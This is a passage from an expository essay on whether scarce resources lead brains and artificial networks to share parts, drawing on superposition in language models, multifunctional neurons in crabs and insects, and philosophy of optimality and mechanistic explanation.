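If each case uses the better arrangement, the error is highest when a third of the appearances coincide. The inequality applies only to the upper part of the table, where coincidences increase the error. In the lower part, one feature's presence is good evidence for the other, so errors occur when only one is present.

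Words in ordinary text are correlated to many different degrees. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained versions of the toy model to compress and rebuild lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Each word was a feature, so the researchers knew exactly which features were present and how often they occurred together.

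They found that overlap could improve the reconstruction. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, and their directions overlapped so that "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the input, but in real passages the network accounted for more than half of the word's variance, because words such as the band members' surnames contributed to the reading. This context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles". In similar passages without the word, a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false readings.

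The number of dimensions affected which features overlapped in an experiment by Prieto and colleagues. They used 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, so that each was most strongly correlated with its neighbours. In networks with fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions also formed a circle, with correlated features close together. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with 12 they were perpendicular. Extreme scarcity therefore favoured overlap between features that tend to occur together, while milder scarcity favoured overlap between features that tend not to.

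Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours helpful overlap. A network that gives every feature a direction of length 1 and filters out the cross-talk has a total squared weight roughly equal to its number of features. A network that relies on correlations can have a total equal to its number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the totals would be about 10,000 and 1,000. In the word networks, clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

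Correlations also make the pattern of sharing more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten networks in each of several settings and compared how the directions for the same classes overlapped. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the average similarity between two networks was 0.17 to 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs. It rose to 0.25 to 0.47 when inputs were correlated in pairs, and to 0.80 to 0.92 when the correlations extended across all of them. Chance alone would not produce patterns this similar, so the data evidently influence which features share directions.

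Measuring the angle between two directions is therefore not enough to tell how much the features interfere. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between features i and j as

I<sub>ij</sub> = ρ<sub>ij</sub> π<sub>ij</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>

Here ρ<sub>ij</sub> is the overlap of their directions, π<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that both are active, and M<sub>ij</sub> is the average product of their strengths when they are. If two features never occur together, their effective interference is zero, however much their directions overlap. If their overlap is 0.2, their effective interference is 0.02 whether they coincide on 10 per cent of inputs with an average product of 1 or on 0.1 per cent with an average product of 100. The illustrative inequality likewise treats frequent small losses and rare large ones as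 equivalent, which may be wrong for an animal that a single large loss can kill.

Costa and Tolooshams applied the measure to sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. Their autoencoders had 16,384 directions and used about 40 at a time to describe activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, the overlap between directions increased overall, while effective interference fell from an early peak. In the most constrained autoencoders, features that were often and strongly active together had nearly perpendicular directions. In autoencoders with more freedom, such as those with separate directions for detecting and reconstructing a feature, the directions of such features overlapped more, because these autoencoders could correct for cross-talk in other ways.

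This supports the idea that overlap matters mainly between features that occur together. But these are the autoencoder's directions, and the language model might arrange its features differently. Costa and Tolooshams call positive interference "constructive", but they mean only that two contributions reinforce each other, which can make a reconstruction better or worse.

### Tasks that share representations

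Multitasking researchers have studied the same question for whole tasks. In *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2016) represent a task as a line from an input to an output, such as from colour to speech. They show that the more tasks share each input and output on average, the fewer tasks a network can perform at once, whatever its architecture. Networks whose connections look random can still multitask fairly well.

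Suppose a network has learned to name colours aloud and to press a key for each shape. These tasks have different inputs and outputs, so the network can do both at once. It then learns to press keys for colours as well. The new task shares an input with colour naming and an output with the shape task, so it conflicts with both. It also makes the original two conflict, because the colour being named can now trigger the wrong key press for the shape, so the network can do only one task at a time.

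Petri and colleagues use this reasoning to predict the maximum number of tasks a network can perform together. They draw a graph with a point for each task and a line between any two tasks that conflict, directly or through a third. The predicted maximum is the size of the largest group of points with no lines between them.

They tested the measure on 480 small networks, each of which had learned between 4 and 30 tasks, one at a time. For each network, they compared the average activity during different tasks and treated two tasks as sharing a representation if their patterns correlated above 0.8. The graphs they built from these patterns predicted almost perfectly how many tasks each network could perform at once with at least 90 per cent accuracy. However, they had fixed some of the weights so that tasks with the same input would share representations. The experiment therefore shows how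 sharing limits multitasking, but not when networks begin to share.

The maximum also assumes the most convenient combination of tasks. If the environment determines which tasks are needed, the average number that a network can perform together grows much more slowly than the network does. In the model, even modest sharing causes this.

Musslick and Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, explain this limit on multitasking as a trade-off between learning and processing. Practicing one task can improve others that share its representation, but those tasks can't be done at the same time. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, calculate when sharing is worthwhile. Their simulated agent can learn quickly with shared representations but must then do tasks one at a time, or it can learn slowly with separate representations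 and do several at once.

Their formula becomes quite simple if each occasion requires either one task or, with probability q, two. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, but an agent with shared representations loses C on the second task because of the delay. Let ρ be the expected number of successes with separate representations divided by the number with shared ones, counted over the same period and giving less weight to later successes if the agent is impatient. Sharing earns more when

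qC < (1 + q)(1 − ρ)

The left side is the probability of needing both tasks multiplied by the loss from a collision, and the right side is the benefit of faster learning. This is the same comparison as in the illustrative inequality. If ρ is 0.5 and the agent needs both tasks on 5 per cent of occasions, sharing is better when C is below 10.5. If it always needs both, the limit falls to 1, the value of C at which the delayed task earns nothing.

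Sagiv and colleagues simulated agents that had to estimate the learning rates and the frequency of multitasking from experience. These agents chose shared representations under a wide range of conditions, even though separate ones would eventually have earned more. In one setting, separate representations took twice as long to learn, the agent was slightly impatient, and 30 per cent of occasions required two to four tasks. According to the formula, sharing was better in this setting unless each step of delay removed more than about three quarters of a task's reward.

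The model assumes, based on earlier simulations, that shared representations are faster to learn, and doesn't derive this from a learning rule. Sharing in the model saves learning time rather than neurons, so the results suggest that timing matters but don't show that neurons are scarce.

Training can also determine whether tasks share representations. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deep convolutional networks, a type often used for images. It controlled sharing by training the networks to do either one task at a time or several at once. This comes close to testing the principle directly, because the training changed whether the networks had to do the tasks at the same time.

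### Networks that separate tasks they never combine

Timing is not the whole explanation, because functions that are never needed together can still end up in separate parts of a network. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognize both faces and objects, with each image requiring only one of the two tasks. The networks developed largely separate systems for these tasks, although nothing in their design required it. Other visual categories also became separate, to varying degrees.

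Johnston and Fusi, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, studied networks that had to apply different rules in different contexts. Even though only one context applied at a time, the networks developed a separate group of units for each when the inputs varied in only a few ways, but not when they varied in many. The timing was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

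Tasks that are always performed together can also share parts. Bullinaria's fully connected networks had to output both the identity and the position of a pattern for every input, and all their hidden units served both tasks. Each output could weight the hidden units differently, so sharing them did not necessarily cause interference between the tasks.

The inequality therefore needs another term. A part that serves two functions may perform each of them less well even when the system needs only one. If K is the loss from this compromise, sharing is worthwhile when

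c > P(both needed) × L + K

Faces and objects probably have a large K. Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained only on objects were poor at recognizing faces, and vice versa, which suggests that the two tasks need different visual features. But in Anderson's account of reuse, a circuit performs the same operation for every function, so K should be small. The saving c may also be small when a network has plenty of units and evaluates all of them anyway.

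If two functions are rarely needed together, there is one less obstacle to sharing parts between them, but that isn't a reason to share. It also matters exactly which combinations of values occur, since in Dorrell and colleagues' theory even a very rare combination of extreme values can favour separate neurons.

### The missing brain data

Nobody appears to have compared how often people or animals need two functions at once with how much of the brain those functions share. Experiments in which people do two tasks together can't replace that comparison. If the tasks interfere, they may share a circuit, but the interference doesn't show whether they came to share it because people rarely needed both at once.

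The closest evidence is a 2015 study, cited by Sagiv and colleagues, in which Garner and Dux reported that training makes multitasking easier by dividing the tasks' representations in frontal, parietal and subcortical regions. This fits the principle if people who have to do two tasks together gradually stop sharing circuits between them. Showing that practising the tasks together caused the change would require a comparison group that practised the same tasks equally often but never together.

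Researchers could test the principle more broadly by recording people's everyday activities, estimating how often each pair of Anderson's task domains is needed within the same second, and comparing this with the pair's overlap in brain activity. If the principle holds, pairs that are seldom needed together should overlap more, after allowing for how similar their operations are. Researchers would have to measure the overlap within individual brains, as Fedorenko and colleagues did for Broca's area.

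Such a correlation could mislead in either direction, since practising two functions together might itself strengthen the connections between their circuits. Petri and colleagues suggest building their task graph from patterns of brain activity, which could predict which tasks a person can do simultaneously. To test whether timing causes the sharing, researchers could repeat those measurements and vary only whether people practise the tasks together or separately.

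## Do smaller and more crowded systems share more?

If scarcity drives sharing, the amount of sharing should depend on how crowded a system is, meaning how many functions or features it has per unit. A brain with ten times as many neurons is less crowded only if it has fewer than ten times as many functions. Experimenters can set both numbers in a toy model, but nobody has a full list of what a brain or a language model represents. Most comparisons therefore count units, while the number of functions or features remains uncertain.

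### Neurons with several jobs in small animals

Niven and Chittka (2010), in *Reuse of identified neurons in multiple neural circuits*, suggest that reuse may be more common in small brains than in large ones. Insects have few neurons and face pressure to keep their brains small and their energy use low. Neurons that can join several circuits make up for some of what a brain loses as it shrinks. Reuse can lengthen the connections within a circuit, but this is less of a problem in insects because even separate parts of their nervous system are close together.

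The examples from snails and locusts are single neurons that researchers can recognize from one animal to the next, which makes them better evidence of shared circuits than fMRI of regions with millions of cells. In the pond snail, three connected neurons generate the breathing rhythm. One of them, RPeD1, is also necessary for many aspects of learning, and removing its cell body can stop the snail from forming long-term memories. In the desert locust, some of the neurons that can reset the flight rhythm are in abdominal segments, which have no wings.

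A shortage of neurons could explain these cases, but so could inheritance. Niven and Chittka cite a proposal that the locust's abdominal neurons are remnants of circuits for limbs that its ancestors lost. If so, the flight system uses them because they were already there.

Small nervous systems also contain neurons with only one function. *Anatomy and activity patterns in a multifunctional motor neuron* gives the example of the motor neurons that control the honeybee's stinger. It suggests that multifunctional circuits may help small animals use limited hardware efficiently, but probably also contribute to the versatility of large brains. If so, we would expect sharing in brains of any size.

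### Two rhythms in the crab's stomach

The best-understood case of shared neurons is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that controls part of a crab's stomach. In the crab *Cancer borealis*, it has only 26 or 27 neurons, according to *When complex neuronal structures may not matter*. They produce the gastric mill rhythm, which moves three teeth inside the stomach to chew food, and the pyloric rhythm, which pumps and filters the chewed food.

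The pyloric rhythm runs all the time and repeats about once a second, while the gastric mill rhythm runs only when other neurons trigger it and takes 6 to 10 seconds per cycle. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* describes how the ventricular dilator (VD) neuron takes part in both. In the gastric mill rhythm, VD helps pull back the two side teeth, so it is active when LG, a neuron that pushes them forward, is silent. VD also fires in time with the pyloric rhythm. The IC neuron combines the two rhythms in a similar way.

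VD is an exception to the idea that functions share a part when they are rarely needed together. The pyloric rhythm never stops, so the crab needs both rhythms whenever it chews. The difference in speed probably helps VD take part in both. An eight-second chewing cycle spans about eight pyloric cycles, so VD can fire with the pyloric rhythm during one part of the chewing cycle and stop firing during another.

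It is less clear that a shortage of neurons explains why the crab shares VD. VD is a motor neuron, and each motor neuron in the ganglion connects to particular stomach muscles. If both rhythms need the same muscle, the neuron that drives it will take part in both, however many other neurons the ganglion has. The ganglion also has four copies of the GM neuron and two of LPG, while most neurons in the chewing circuit have a single copy. If the ganglion were very short of neurons, it might have lost some of these extra copies before it came to share VD, unless the muscles need them.

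The amount of sharing can also change while the number of neurons stays the same. The neuron LPG normally fires only with the pyloric (pumping) rhythm. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024), researchers applied a neuropeptide (a small protein-like signalling molecule) to the ganglion and silenced a neuron called LP. LPG then alternated between long, slow bursts in time with chewing and short, fast ones in time with pumping. This flexibility may be valuable because the ganglion has only 26 neurons, but that number doesn't determine which neurons take part in both rhythms at a given moment.

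### Comparing species

The roundworm *C. elegans* is another good place to look for sharing because it has only about 300 neurons. *A single neuron in C. elegans orchestrates multiple motor outputs* describes one neuron that drives several kinds of movement. It also notes that researchers have found neurons associated with multiple motor programs in flies and mice.

According to *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C. elegans*, recordings from many neurons at once have revealed signals about movement in far more of the brain than researchers had expected. This is true of both worms and rodents, whose visual cortex carries signals about their facial expressions and body movements. *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* points out that rodent and primate cortex also have neurons with mixed selectivity, so mixed selectivity is not peculiar to the worm's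 compact nervous system. It adds that some worm neurons that seem mixed might keep their functions separate, in different compartments of the same cell.

None of this work reports the proportion of neurons with several functions in a way that allows a fair comparison between species. Differences in how much each circuit has been studied would also distort such a comparison. Suppose that every neuron in two animals takes part in exactly 2 of 20 behaviours. If researchers test 15 behaviours in the first animal, they will find both uses of a given neuron with probability (15 × 14)/(20 × 19), or 55 per cent. If they test only three in the second, the probability is (3 × 2)/(20 × 19), or 1.6 per cent. The first animal's neurons will look far more versatile, although neurons in both animals have the same number of uses.

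Decades of work on the crab's ganglion have given researchers more chances to find neurons with several functions, which can make sharing look more common there than in less-studied systems. Human fMRI can also overstate sharing, because it can't distinguish single cells. Counts of shared neurons in crabs therefore can't be compared directly with counts of shared regions in people.

Sea slugs allow a better comparison, because researchers can identify the same neurons in several species. *Neurochemical and Neuroanatomical Identification of Central Pattern Generator Neuron Homologues* examined C2, a neuron that helps some species swim by bending their bodies up and down. Three species that can't swim this way also have C2, so it probably had another function in their common ancestor. The DSIs, a group of neurons, are involved in feeding and in crawling or contracting the foot in every species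 tested. In two species, *Tritonia* and *Pleurobranchaea*, they also help produce swimming.

The DSIs therefore have an extra use in species with an extra behaviour, which fits the idea that sharing increases when a nervous system has more to do. However, the comparison didn't test whether the swimming species had fewer neurons to spare. The finding fits Anderson's search account equally well, since the DSIs could have evolved a role in swimming simply because they produced a suitable pattern.

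*Oikopleura*, a tiny marine relative of the vertebrates, has only about 130 neurons, but *Behavioral ontogeny in a pelagic tunicate reveals developmental maturation and context-dependent modulation* (2026) finds that it has a rich set of behaviours. A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons, over 700 times as many, but surely not 700 times as many behaviours, so *Oikopleura*'s neurons are probably more crowded, with more behaviours per neuron. This doesn't require sharing neurons between behaviours, because *Oikopleura* could produce each behaviour in a simpler way that needs fewer neurons.

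### The insect neck

Crowding can also vary within one animal. Nearly all signals between an insect's brain and body pass through the neck connective, a bundle of axons (the long output fibres of neurons), so if scarce channels lead to sharing, the neck is a good place to look for it.

Wood, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Neural bottlenecks*, estimated the number of axons in the neck connective of the hawkmoth *Manduca sexta*. They combined 452 electron microscope images into a complete cross-section of one half of the connective, counted 4,437 axons and doubled that to get a total of 8,874.

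| Insect | Neurons in the brain | Axons in the neck |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 150,000–200,000 | about 3,700 |
| Hawkmoth | about 1 million (from a related species) | 8,874 |
| Desert locust | – | about 6,200 |

The hawkmoth's brain has at least five times as many neurons as the fly's, but its neck has only 2.4 times as many axons, so the moth's neck is the tighter bottleneck by this measure. Much of the anatomical difference between the two necks is in the thickness of the axons rather than their number. The moth has many giant axons, which carry signals faster. It needs them because its neck connective is about a centimetre long, compared with about a fifth of a millimetre in the fly.

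Having fewer axons per brain neuron doesn't necessarily mean that each axon carries more kinds of signal. About 60 per cent of the related moth's brain neurons are in its optic lobes, which process the input from its large eyes. Wood and colleagues suggest that the neck carries only the results of this processing, such as the direction of a moving target, and that a large insect may not need many more of these results than a small one. They also estimate that the moth's neck could carry more than 40,000 bits per second even at a modest 5 bits per second per axon, which may be enough.

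Recordings from the fruit fly's neck give little sign of sharing. *Descending neuron population dynamics during odor-evoked and spontaneous limb-dependent behaviors* studied neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body. The fly has only about 1,300 of these, so on a simple scarcity account, at least some should be used for more than one behaviour. Most of the neurons recorded were active during walking, and smaller numbers during head grooming or rest, but the researchers found none that were active during several behaviours. They tested only a few behaviours, so they could have missed other uses, and a "walking" neuron might still carry several signals about walking.

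### Compressed sensing

In *Compressed sensing, sparsity, and dimensionality in neuronal information processing and data analysis*, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2012) review mathematics suggesting that a large group of neurons could send its whole pattern of activity along far fewer axons if only a few of the neurons are active at a time. Each axon would carry a weighted mixture of many neurons' signals, and the receiving region would recover the original pattern from these mixtures.

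A counting argument shows roughly how many channels this takes. If 10 of 1,000 neurons are active, there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible sets of active neurons, and telling them apart takes about 78 bits. For k active neurons out of d, the number of bits is of order k log(d/k) when k is much smaller than d. If each channel carries a fixed number of bits, the number of channels has to grow at least this fast. Compressed sensing theory shows that this many channels are also enough, up to a constant factor. With natural logarithms, the formula gives 46 channels for the example above. The same trade-off limits the toy models of superposition.

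The saving depends on how the receiver decodes the mixture. Shi and colleagues explain that a single linear readout that works for every combination of k active neurons needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k². With 1,000 active neurons (k) out of a million (d), k log(d/k) is about 6,900, but k² is a million, so a linear readout would save nothing. To reduce the width, the receiver would have to search for the smallest set of active neurons that explains the mixture, which takes more computation.

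The axon counts can't show whether insects use this method. If 0.1 per cent of neurons were active in both brains, a moth with a million neurons would need five times as many axons as a fly with 200,000. If 200 neurons were active in both, the moth would need only 1.2 times as many. The actual ratio of 2.4 would fit 200 active neurons in the fly and about 425 in the moth, but without a measurement of how many neurons are active, almost any ratio could be made to fit. The comparison is also rough because the neck carries signals in both directions.

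Discarding information can also reduce the number of axons, and Wood and colleagues' explanation relies on this. To distinguish it from compressed sensing, researchers would have to record on both sides of a bottleneck. If the bottleneck uses compressed sensing, single axons should carry mixtures of unrelated signals, and the receiving side should retain enough information to reconstruct the original pattern. The fly recordings don't look like such mixtures, since they show separate neurons for walking and grooming.

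### Wider language models

In artificial networks, researchers can compare models of different widths directly. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the output heads of four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output head is the last part of the network and has one direction for each token the model can produce. A typical model has more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

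The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width. Geometry explains why. For n directions of length 1, with n greater than m, the average squared overlap can't be lower than

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When n is much larger than m, this is close to 1/m and hardly depends on n.

| Width (m) | Features (n) | Lowest average squared overlap | Features per dimension |
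|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0009 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 10,000 | 0.00015 | 2.5 |
| 4,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 250 |

Suppose a model grows from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and from 10,000 features to a million. The overlap between a typical pair of features falls by almost three quarters, but the number of features per dimension rises from 10 to 250. Smaller overlaps therefore don't show that a wider model shares less. Sharing does fall in the output head if the vocabulary stays the same, because the same number of tokens has more dimensions to use, but the rest of the network has no fixed list of things to represent.

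Liu and colleagues also related width to the models' loss, their average error in predicting text. They fitted the formula

L = C/m<sup>α</sup> + L<sub>0</sub>

where L<sub>0</sub> is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width. The best value of α was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width reduces the first part by about 47 per cent. The exponent describes how quickly the loss falls, not how quickly sharing does. It is close to the value of 1 that they expected if overlap causes most of the width-dependent loss. But larger models are also deeper, and the layers before the output head contribute to the loss too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument requires the two contributions to shrink at similar rates.

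In their toy model, crowding isn't the only influence on sharing. With 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, they changed only the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With strong weight decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. When they reversed the penalty, so that training pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented nearly all the features in superposition and had a lower loss.

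In Prieto and colleagues' word networks, by contrast, weight decay encouraged overlap between related words. The difference probably comes from the data, because Liu and colleagues used independent features and their network could reduce its weights only by dropping some of them. Language models show strong superposition without a reversed weight penalty, and Liu and colleagues don't know why.

### Counting effective features

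Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features per neuron directly. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculate p<sub>i</sub>, the share of the autoencoder's total activity that comes from feature i. The number of effective features is

F = e<sup>H</sup>, where H = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>

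Four features with equal shares of the activity count as four, but if one has 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing this effective number of features, F, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, so a value above 1 means more effective features than neurons. In toy models with known features, this measure correlated strongly (0.94) with a reference calculated from the weights.

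Bereska and colleagues made networks more crowded without changing the task. They compressed the activations of small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences into fewer and fewer dimensions. The reversal network began with 45 dimensions and about 12 effective features, or 0.3 per dimension. As the dimensions decreased, this ratio rose only to 1. With further compression, the network lost features and eventually failed, probably because these tasks need most of their features on every input, as did the toy models that dropped features instead of sharing dimensions.

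They also studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to make it fail. They use "abundance" and "scarcity" to describe how a network responds to this training, not whether narrow networks share more than wide ones. With easy tasks or wide layers, the number of effective features grew, by up to double in networks that only had to tell two classes apart. With hard tasks or narrow layers, it fell by as much as 60 per cent. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes.

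This result can be reconciled with the scarcity explanation, even though the networks with the least room ended up with fewer features per neuron than before. Adversarial training makes small errors more harmful, including those caused by cross-talk. A narrow network can reduce cross-talk only by dropping features, while a wide one has room to add features that help it resist the altered images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a similar effect, cutting the number of effective features by up to half. The drop was sharpest in narrow networks, probably because each feature needed backup copies on several units.

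The measure is better for comparisons than for absolute counts, because the result depends on the autoencoder. In an early layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 autoencoder features were active at some point, but Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features in one part of their paper and 10,000 in another. Both figures are many times the layer's roughly 500 neurons. Bereska and colleagues have not yet applied the method to models with billions of parameters.

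### More units or more to represent?

When the list of features is fixed, adding units reduces crowding, as in the output head. But a language model's training text contains many rare facts and patterns that a small model doesn't represent. A larger model can use its extra dimensions to separate the features it already has or to represent new ones. Rarer features can be packed more densely, so a model that keeps adding them could become more crowded as it grows. For example, if the number of features grew in proportion to the number of weights in a square layer (m² for width m), doubling the width would double the features per dimension.

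Pythia models would be good for testing this because they come in many sizes. Researchers could train equally large autoencoders on corresponding layers of each model and compare the effective features per dimension. The autoencoders would have to be much larger than the widest layer, because their size limits how high the measure can go. Bereska and colleagues used four autoencoder features per neuron in their adversarial experiments, so their measure could not exceed 4.

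Larger brains also seem to use many of their extra neurons for new information. The hawkmoth's optic lobes alone contain about 600,000 neurons, at least three times as many as the fruit fly's whole brain, and they serve eyes with more facets. The moth has more visual information to process as well as more neurons, and nobody has measured whether each neuron does fewer things.

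## What would a shared efficiency principle explain?

Even if researchers counted the functions of every neuron or unit, in insects and language models of every size, and found that more crowded systems always share parts more, they would still have to decide what this explained. The claim that brains and artificial networks both share parts because parts are scarce could describe a single cause behind two effects, a mechanism, or a reason why some arrangements are better than others, and each of these needs different evidence.

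### Common causes and convergence

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out the standard account of common causes in *The Direction of Time* (1956). He held that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then an earlier event causes both. Once we know whether the earlier event occurred, learning about one of the two events gives no further information about the other.

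Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurants. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is bad on 10 per cent of nights. Each actor has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, so each is ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on 2.9 per cent of nights, but the actual figure is 7.3 per cent. On nights with good food, both are ill 1 per cent of the time, which is the rate expected from two unrelated 10 per cent chances.

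Neural reuse and superposition don't fit this pattern because they are two general facts. A correlation would require a series of occasions on which a brain and a network each either share their own parts or don't. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about fish and chips and tempura. Both seem to descend from a dish that Moors cooked in thirteenth-century Iberia, but they are not an instance of Reichenbach's principle because no probabilities are involved.

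The scarcity explanation is instead a claim about convergence, in which separate causes of the same kind have similar effects. Making neurons scarcer in mice would change nothing in a language model. But if scarcity works the same way in both, making units scarcer in a language model should change how much it shares them, in the same direction as in mice. Finding sharing in both systems is much weaker evidence than finding that change, because similar outcomes can have unrelated causes. The encyclopedia cites Elliott Sober's example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen for centuries.

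Brains and language models may still have a common cause, roughly in Reichenbach's sense. Language models learn from text that people write about the world their brains deal with. If most things in that world are present only rarely, both systems receive the kind of input that makes sharing work. This would explain why a condition for sharing holds in both, but not why either system needs to economize on parts.

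### Mechanisms and reasons

A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts and how they interact to produce what it does. De Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, consider such explanations the main goal of their field. The French-and-dog unit carries its two features with opposite signs, which two ReLUs separate. The crab's VD neuron serves two rhythms because it receives signals at two speeds. These mechanisms have almost nothing in common, so one principle can't explain both mechanistically. At most, it could explain why both systems have some mechanism for sharing.

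Philosophers disagree about how closely a model has to match a mechanism to explain it. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), Craver and Kaplan proposed in 2011 that a model explains only if it describes the underlying mechanism to some extent. Cao and Yamins loosened this requirement in 2024 to allow for abstraction, so that a deep convolutional network could count as an explanation of the primate visual system. A toy model of superposition has no spikes or synapses, but by the looser standard it might explain something about a brain, though only if the brain has counterparts to the model's abstract parts, such as overlapping patterns of activity and a later stage that filters out small errors.

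To give an optimality explanation, researchers work out the best way to do a task under its constraints and compare it with what the system does. *Optimality Explanations* gives the example of an animal choosing between two kinds of food that take equally long to process, where the model predicts that it will choose the one with more energy. The model assumes that evolution produced this preference, without describing the steps.

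The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that much of computational neuroscience relies on explanations of this kind, which appeal to efficient coding and are not just incomplete mechanistic ones. Normalization, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input relative to the total input to its group, illustrates the idea. He and Wu (2026), in *The Lagrangian Brain*, derive it from a budget E for the group's total activity. If neuron i receives input h<sub>i</sub> and σ is a constant, its activity is

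x<sub>i</sub> = E h<sub>i</sub> / (σ + Σ<sub>j</sub> h<sub>j</sub>)

With E = 10 and σ = 2, inputs of 3 and 5 produce activities of 3 and 5. Doubling both inputs raises the activities only to 3.3 and 5.6. Many biological mechanisms can carry out this kind of computation, so in Chirimuuta's view the details of any one mechanism explain little about why the computation is so widespread. Sharing could likewise arise through many different mechanisms for the same reason.

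Other philosophers reply that an optimality explanation still depends on a mechanism, because researchers have to show that the neurons carry out the best strategy. This demand is fair here, because calculating that shared neurons would save energy doesn't show that a brain shares them for that reason, or even that it shares them.

### Why hard tasks might lead to similar solutions

Artificial networks can help test such reasons. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, point to cases in which networks optimized for a task develop the same characteristics as people who perform it. If the network and people have only the task in common, the task is probably why both have those characteristics.

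The same method can show that a biological constraint isn't necessary. The networks that Dobs and colleagues trained on faces and objects separated the two tasks, although their connections had no length and their activity used no metabolic energy. Limits on wiring length and on the energy used by spikes therefore can't be necessary for such a separation, though they might still contribute to it in brains. Researchers could also add one biological constraint at a time until a network shares its parts as a brain does.

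Cao and Yamins offer a more general reason to expect brains and networks to be alike, which they call the contravariance principle. For a network of a given size, a hard task has few solutions compared with an easy one, so two systems that both solve a hard task are likely to resemble each other. They developed this as an informal philosophical idea, which Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn into theorems about pairs of artificial networks with similar architectures.

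They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map, plus a constant, turns one network's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from scale. The main theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, every unit whose nonlinearity the task uses has a match in the other network. A ReLU's response changes slope where its input crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove that change, so the two networks' changes of slope have to line up.

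If a task requires at least m such units and the layer has d, the theorem guarantees matches for at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units. For a task that needs 80 units, that is at least 80 per cent of a layer of 100, but only 8 per cent of a layer of 1,000. The guarantee is strongest when a network has few spare units. Scarcity could therefore make two systems resemble each other even if neither uses the same part for several functions, since the matching units might each have one function or several.

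Scarcity may also determine how much a system shares its resources among functions, but not which functions share them. Toy networks of equal width, trained on the same uncorrelated features, overlapped those features in quite different patterns. Many ways of packing the features worked about equally well, so the task was not "hard" in the sense of having few good solutions.

*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) proposes a still broader reason for convergence. It argues that systems must predict their surroundings to persist, that prediction requires compression, and that limited resources make efficient compression necessary. On this account, brains and networks should represent the same stable regularities. But one system could represent those regularities with dedicated parts and another with shared ones.

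### A cost for every trait

A well-known weakness of optimality explanations is that they can mistake a by-product for something that arose because it was useful. Gould and Lewontin (1979) illustrate this in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* with the dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on rounded arches. Any dome on such arches leaves four tapering triangular spaces between them, but the mosaics in these spaces fit so well that a visitor might think the architects made the spaces for the mosaics. Shared neurons could also be a by-product. Random connections produce neurons with mixed responses, as in the simulated reservoir, and an animal might later find a use for them.

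Gould and Lewontin's main complaint is that when a part turns out not to be the best possible, biologists call it a compromise with some other demand, so the failure never counts against the optimality approach.

One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away. When they returned, each male attacked both the dummy and his own mate. The males were much less aggressive towards both on two later visits, after the eggs had been laid. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while it can still affect who fathers the chicks. Gould and Lewontin suggest that the males may simply have recognized the dummy. When other researchers repeated the study with a related species, the males did not attack their mates. The researchers proposed that replacement females were scarce in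 that species, which made attacking a mate too risky, and concluded that both studies fitted evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin question the use of "a theory that cannot fail in careful study".

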